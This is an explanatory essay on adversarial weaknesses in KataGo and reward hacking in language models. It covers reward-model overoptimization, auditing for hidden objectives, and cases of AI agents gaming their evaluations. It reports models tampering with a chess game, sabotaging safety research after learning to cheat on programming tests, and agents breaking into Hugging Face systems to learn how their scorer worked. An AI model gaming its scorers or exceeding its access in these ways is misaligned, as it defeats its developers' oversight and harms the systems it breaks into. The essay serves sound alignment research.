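Gleave and colleagues read the attacks on KataGo as a warning about deep learning in general. KataGo's losses went against many people's expectation that such weaknesses would disappear once systems became capable enough. On that view, a little static might fool an ordinary image classifier, but not one that could see as well as a person. Gleave and colleagues conclude that even very capable systems often learn representations that fail in unusual cases, and they advise against using such systems where security is critical.

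In an online discussion of the researchers' article, one commenter called the result a curiosity at best, probably caused by large loops on the game board and almost certainly fixable with new training. Another participant replied that people might stop finding weaknesses in Go programs only because few had a reason to look. This participant asked the sceptics for testable predictions, and thought that many people in 2015 would have predicted that such attacks could not work against a vastly superhuman Go program. One of the researchers recalled that about half the people he had spoken to beforehand thought he was extremely unlikely to find a weakness, while the rest thought one so obviously existed that demonstrating it was pointless.

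The commenter's prediction was wrong for the KataGo networks that Tseng and colleagues tested, which lost to new kinds of ring after further training. The evidence from language models is more mixed. They have comparable weaknesses even though they learn from text rather than self-play, so self-play can't be the only source of such failures. But the causes may have little in common. KataGo's training games rarely included large rings, whereas language models seem to have trouble identifying which parts of a prompt matter. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did only slightly worse on rewritten problems, which suggests that better training can remove much of a known weakness.

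A fairer test of the two positions would search for misleading sentences against a current model, train the model on the results, and then search again. People would also solve the altered problems to confirm that the added sentences were harmless. If each round of attack took much more effort than the last, the critics would have good reason to expect training to fix the problem. If new sentences stayed about as easy to find, as new ring attacks did after KataGo's retraining, that would support the warning.

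## How the errors of a reward model become another model's objective

When developers train a model against a learned judge, weaknesses in the judge may lead the model to become good at pursuing the wrong objective. Gleave and colleagues describe this as a subtler problem than attacks by outsiders. The attacks on KataGo made it lose some games, but they didn't teach any other system the wrong objective.

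Language models are the main example of a reward model's errors becoming another model's objective. Training a language model takes far more ratings than people can supply, so developers train a reward model, a network that predicts human judgements, and use its scores instead.

### The training loop

A typical version works like this:

1. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
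2. Developers train the reward model to predict these choices. It gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$, and its predicted probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ is $1/(1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))})$. If the scores are 9 and 7, for example, the probability is 88%.
3. Developers freeze the reward model and train the language model to write answers that get higher scores.
4. A penalty usually discourages the language model from moving too far from its starting point.
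5. In the online version, people compare some of the new answers, developers retrain the reward model on their choices, and the loop repeats.

In the third step, the language model is in the adversary's position and the reward model is the frozen victim. But the Go adversary was rewarded for winning the game, as scored by ordinary code, so KataGo's mistakes were only a means to that. The language model's reward is the reward model's score, so it is rewarded just as much for an answer that the reward model overrates as for one that is really better.

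The *CoinRun* agents' reward was correct throughout training, but here the reward is wrong in some places even during training, so a model that learns to exploit those errors has learned what training rewarded. This is usually called reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

KataGo's search similarly favours positions that its value head overrates. However, self-play continues from those positions, and the real results correct the value head. A reward model gets such a correction only if people judge the new answers.

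### A judge that overrates length

Suppose the quality of an answer depends only on its length, and people rate an answer of $n$ paragraphs at $6n-n^2$. The reward model has seen comparisons only between answers of one to three paragraphs, and it has learned the simple rule $2n+3$:

| Paragraphs | People's rating | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 11 |
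| 5 | 5 | 13 |
| 6 | 0 | 15 |

The reward model ranks every pair in its training data correctly, so a test on similar answers would reveal no errors. If a language model trained against it starts out writing two-paragraph answers, the answers improve at first, as they grow to three paragraphs. With further training they reach six paragraphs, the length at which they score highest but people find them worthless.

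A penalty for moving away from the starting point can prevent this. If the penalty is $(n-2)^2$, the total score is highest at three paragraphs, the length people like best. With half that penalty, it is highest at four. Nobody can tell from the reward model's scores alone which penalty is right.

Another round of human comparisons would also help, because people would mark down the six-paragraph answers. The retrained reward model might then weight length correctly but overweight something else, such as a confident tone, and the language model would learn to produce that instead.

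### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model can be optimised for a reward model's score before its answers get worse. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they treated the "gold" scores of a reward model with six billion parameters as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers ranked by the gold model, then optimised language models against the smaller ones.

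They measured the distance $d$ that a language model had moved as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. One way to optimise is best-of-$n$, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The other is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. The gain in the gold score followed

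$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, for instance, best-of-$n$ reaches its peak at $d=2$, which means choosing from about 147 answers, and gains 1. Choosing from about 22,000 answers gives $d=3$ and a gain of only 0.75. The extra choice makes the answer worse because it gives the reward model more chances to find one that it badly overrates.

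Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. This makes it more credible than a curve fitted after all the results were known.

Random errors alone would not explain the fall. If a reward model's score were true quality plus independent noise with the same spread as quality, then raising the score by two points would raise quality by one on average. Optimisation would improve the answers less than the score suggested, but it would not make them worse. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. In related experiments, they had seen language models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. KataGo's trouble with rings is similar, because rings were rare in its training games.

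Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger language model did not exploit the reward model more, but Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. They also found that a penalty on distance had about the same effect as stopping training early, but cautioned that this could depend on their settings.

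These experiments used models from the GPT-3 series, which Gao and colleagues did not think could deliberately manipulate a judge. They warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

### What newer work adds

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern of over-optimisation in these methods. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted them well when GPT-4's preferences were the measure of quality. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. People's comparisons leave some answers untested, whether or not developers use them to train a separate reward model.

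Other researchers have copied the approach of the Go attacks more directly. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a language model trained to find answers that leading reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, misjudge. Adding these answers to a reward model's training data reduced reward hacking and made later training more stable. KataGo's history suggests a harder test, in which a new adversary attacks the retrained reward model.

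How much more human data would help is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their mathematical model, the average gain $\Delta$ in true quality can be no more than

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the allowed divergence from the starting model, $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among answers, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They also prove that one can get within a constant factor of roughly this limit. When data is the limiting factor, doubling the maximum gain means raising $1+2pM$ to its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

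The mathematical model is pessimistic because it treats the quality of each answer as independent, so comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third, whereas real reward models learn general patterns. But Aouad and colleagues found similar growth in experiments with real networks. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, $\log M$ for 99.0%, and $M$ for 57.1%. The exact formula is therefore uncertain, but returns clearly diminish as $M$ grows.

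Their result applies to comparisons chosen in advance, not to the online loop, in which people are supposed to look at what the language model is currently doing and correct it.

### Whether this is dangerous or only expensive

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post co-written by Adam Gleave, one of the researchers who attacked KataGo, argues that most plans for aligning AI systems rely on helper systems to train or check the main one, and that these plans will fail if the main system exploits its helpers. Gleave and Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, debated the post online that year. Gleave considered the risk of exploitation high when the main system learns from a reward model's score, and lower when it learns by imitating people, since it then gains little by fooling anyone.

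Greenblatt thought that a weak reward model mainly means developers need more human data. The reward model only has to be right about the answers that the current language model tends to write. When the language model starts exploiting an error, people see the bad answers and mark them down, and the retrained reward model is good enough for the next stretch of training. He also thought larger models were learning from human feedback more efficiently, and that companies had strong commercial reasons to continue this trend.

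Gleave largely agreed about the ordinary online loop. He thought that at worst the language model would go from one exploit to the next and end up useless, but probably not very dangerous. He was less sure that the amount of data would stay manageable. The number of corrections needed might grow in proportion to the difficulty of the task if the reward model generalises well from them, but exponentially if people have to correct most exploits one by one. He also pointed out that deliberate adversarial training had left other models vulnerable, and saw no reason why the accidental adversarial training in this loop should work better.

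The nine rounds of attack and defence on KataGo give some support to both men's expectations. Early in each round, the network learned to beat its current adversary most of the time, which is all that Greenblatt's argument needs. But each retrained adversary found another kind of ring that the network misjudged, which suggests that developers may have to correct exploits one by one, as Gleave feared. The comparison makes reward models look easier to correct than they are, because KataGo's training got the correct result of every game from the rules with almost no effort.

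The estimates for language models are also mixed. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same amount of optimisation into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model in each, would add

$$\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\log k$$

to the final gold score. With four rounds this is about $1.4\,\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d$, so fresh feedback helps most where over-optimisation would have done the most damage. The calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good as the last, and they had not tested it. Greenblatt also suggested that methods without a separate reward model should remove Gleave's worry. Gleave guessed that they would only hide the problem, and the 2024 results on those methods support him.

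Greenblatt and Gleave disagreed more about what happens if training sometimes rewards an exploit before anyone corrects it. Greenblatt expected this to make the model somewhat less useful and nothing worse. He thought companies would notice early because even unsophisticated models exploit reward models. Gleave worried that the reward might strengthen some part of the model that works against its developers' interests. Later corrections might remove that part, or might only train it to avoid detection.

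Gleave suggested a way to avoid rewarding exploits at all. Developers would train the language model for a while, collect human judgements of its output, and update the reward model. They would then return the language model to its earlier state and repeat the training, moving on only once people approved of what it produced. He expected this to need more data, and thought the amount of extra data would be a useful measure of how serious the weakness was. Greenblatt didn't see which safety problem the method would solve.

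### When people cannot judge the answers

Greenblatt's argument depends on people recognising bad answers, and he said that they must be hard for the AI to fool. In the length example, people rated six paragraphs at 0, which corrected the reward model. If long answers had impressed them too, the next round of comparisons would have confirmed the error.

Gao and colleagues mention an early case in which people watched a robotic hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball, but it learned only to appear to grasp it. Their own experiments leave out this kind of error, in which the labels depart from what people want, because they measured only how far a reward model departs from its labels.

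The problem grows when the work is too complicated for people to judge, such as a very long proof or a large program. Under some proposals, AI systems would help. For example, two of them could argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Greenblatt thought the same reasoning about extra data would apply there. Gleave disagreed, because an answer that fools both the person and the AI assistants would produce no correction.

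He also gave what he considered the best argument for Greenblatt's side. Such methods already have to handle people saying they don't know, so if a reward model could reliably recognise unfamiliar answers and leave them unscored, the method could treat these as further questions to work on. But detecting deliberately misleading inputs is an unsolved problem.

So for tasks where people can tell good answers from bad ones at a reasonable cost, the problem seems to be a need for more data. Where they can't, more of the same data would not remove the error, and Gleave's concern is much harder to dismiss.

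### A habit or a general objective

A language model that learns to write six paragraphs because the judge favors long answers has exploited the judge, but it may have learned only to write long answers, without any aim concerning the judge. Another model might write whatever it expects the judge to like. The two models behave identically until the judge's preferences change, or until they learn about a preference that training never rewarded.

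In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere deliberately built a model of the second kind and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They first trained it on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. The model also exploited others that appeared only in the documents. Separate habits would not explain this, because training had never rewarded those behaviours. The model appears to have combined a general aim of getting high scores from reward models with its beliefs about what they reward.

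The researchers then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model without telling them how it had been trained. Three teams could examine the training data and the network's internals as well as question the model, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only question the model and failed. With so few teams, this is weak evidence about which kind of access is necessary, but it fits the argument that behaviour alone leaves many explanations open.

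The task may also have been easier than a real audit. The training data contained documents about the biases that the model exploited, so a team could find the objective by searching the data. An objective that arose by accident might not be documented there.

### Cases that nobody planted

Other studies have found language models competently pursuing a goal that nobody meant to give them.

In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI systems, asked language models to beat a strong chess program. Some reasoning models tampered with the game instead of trying to play better chess. Other models did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. One model wrote in its reasoning that its task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly.

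Unlike KataGo, which rates its losing moves as winning, this model seems to have evaluated its position correctly and looked for another way to win. This is a much clearer case of pursuing an unintended end, but that end came from taking the instruction it had just received too literally. The study doesn't show that the model would still pursue a win after the conversation ended, so it is better evidence of a tendency to satisfy instructions by any available means than of a lasting objective.

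Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) found that a model that had learned in training to pass programming tests without doing the work also misbehaved in ways that training had not rewarded, including sabotaging AI safety research and cooperating with people who had harmful aims. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked on longer tasks as an agent.

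The misbehaviour went beyond programming tests, which gives some support to Gleave's worry that rewarding exploits could have wider effects. But the model's conduct depended so much on the setting that it is harder to say it had acquired one lasting objective. When the researchers instead told the model during training that such shortcuts were acceptable, it still took them, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The reward for cheating was the same in both cases, so what spread to other tasks seems to have depended also on what cheating meant in the context of the instructions.

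In the most recent case, in July 2026, many OpenAI agents taking a cyber-security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI agents, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

An agent trained against many automatic scorers might learn that finding out how a scorer works usually raises its score. It could then look for the scorer out of habit whenever it detects that it is being tested, or because it aims for high scores in general. METR's finding fits both explanations, and a single evaluation can't distinguish them. A better test would give similar agents a task with no scorer and check whether they still looked for one. It would then tell them that a scorer was faulty and check whether they did the intended task or aimed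 for the faulty score.
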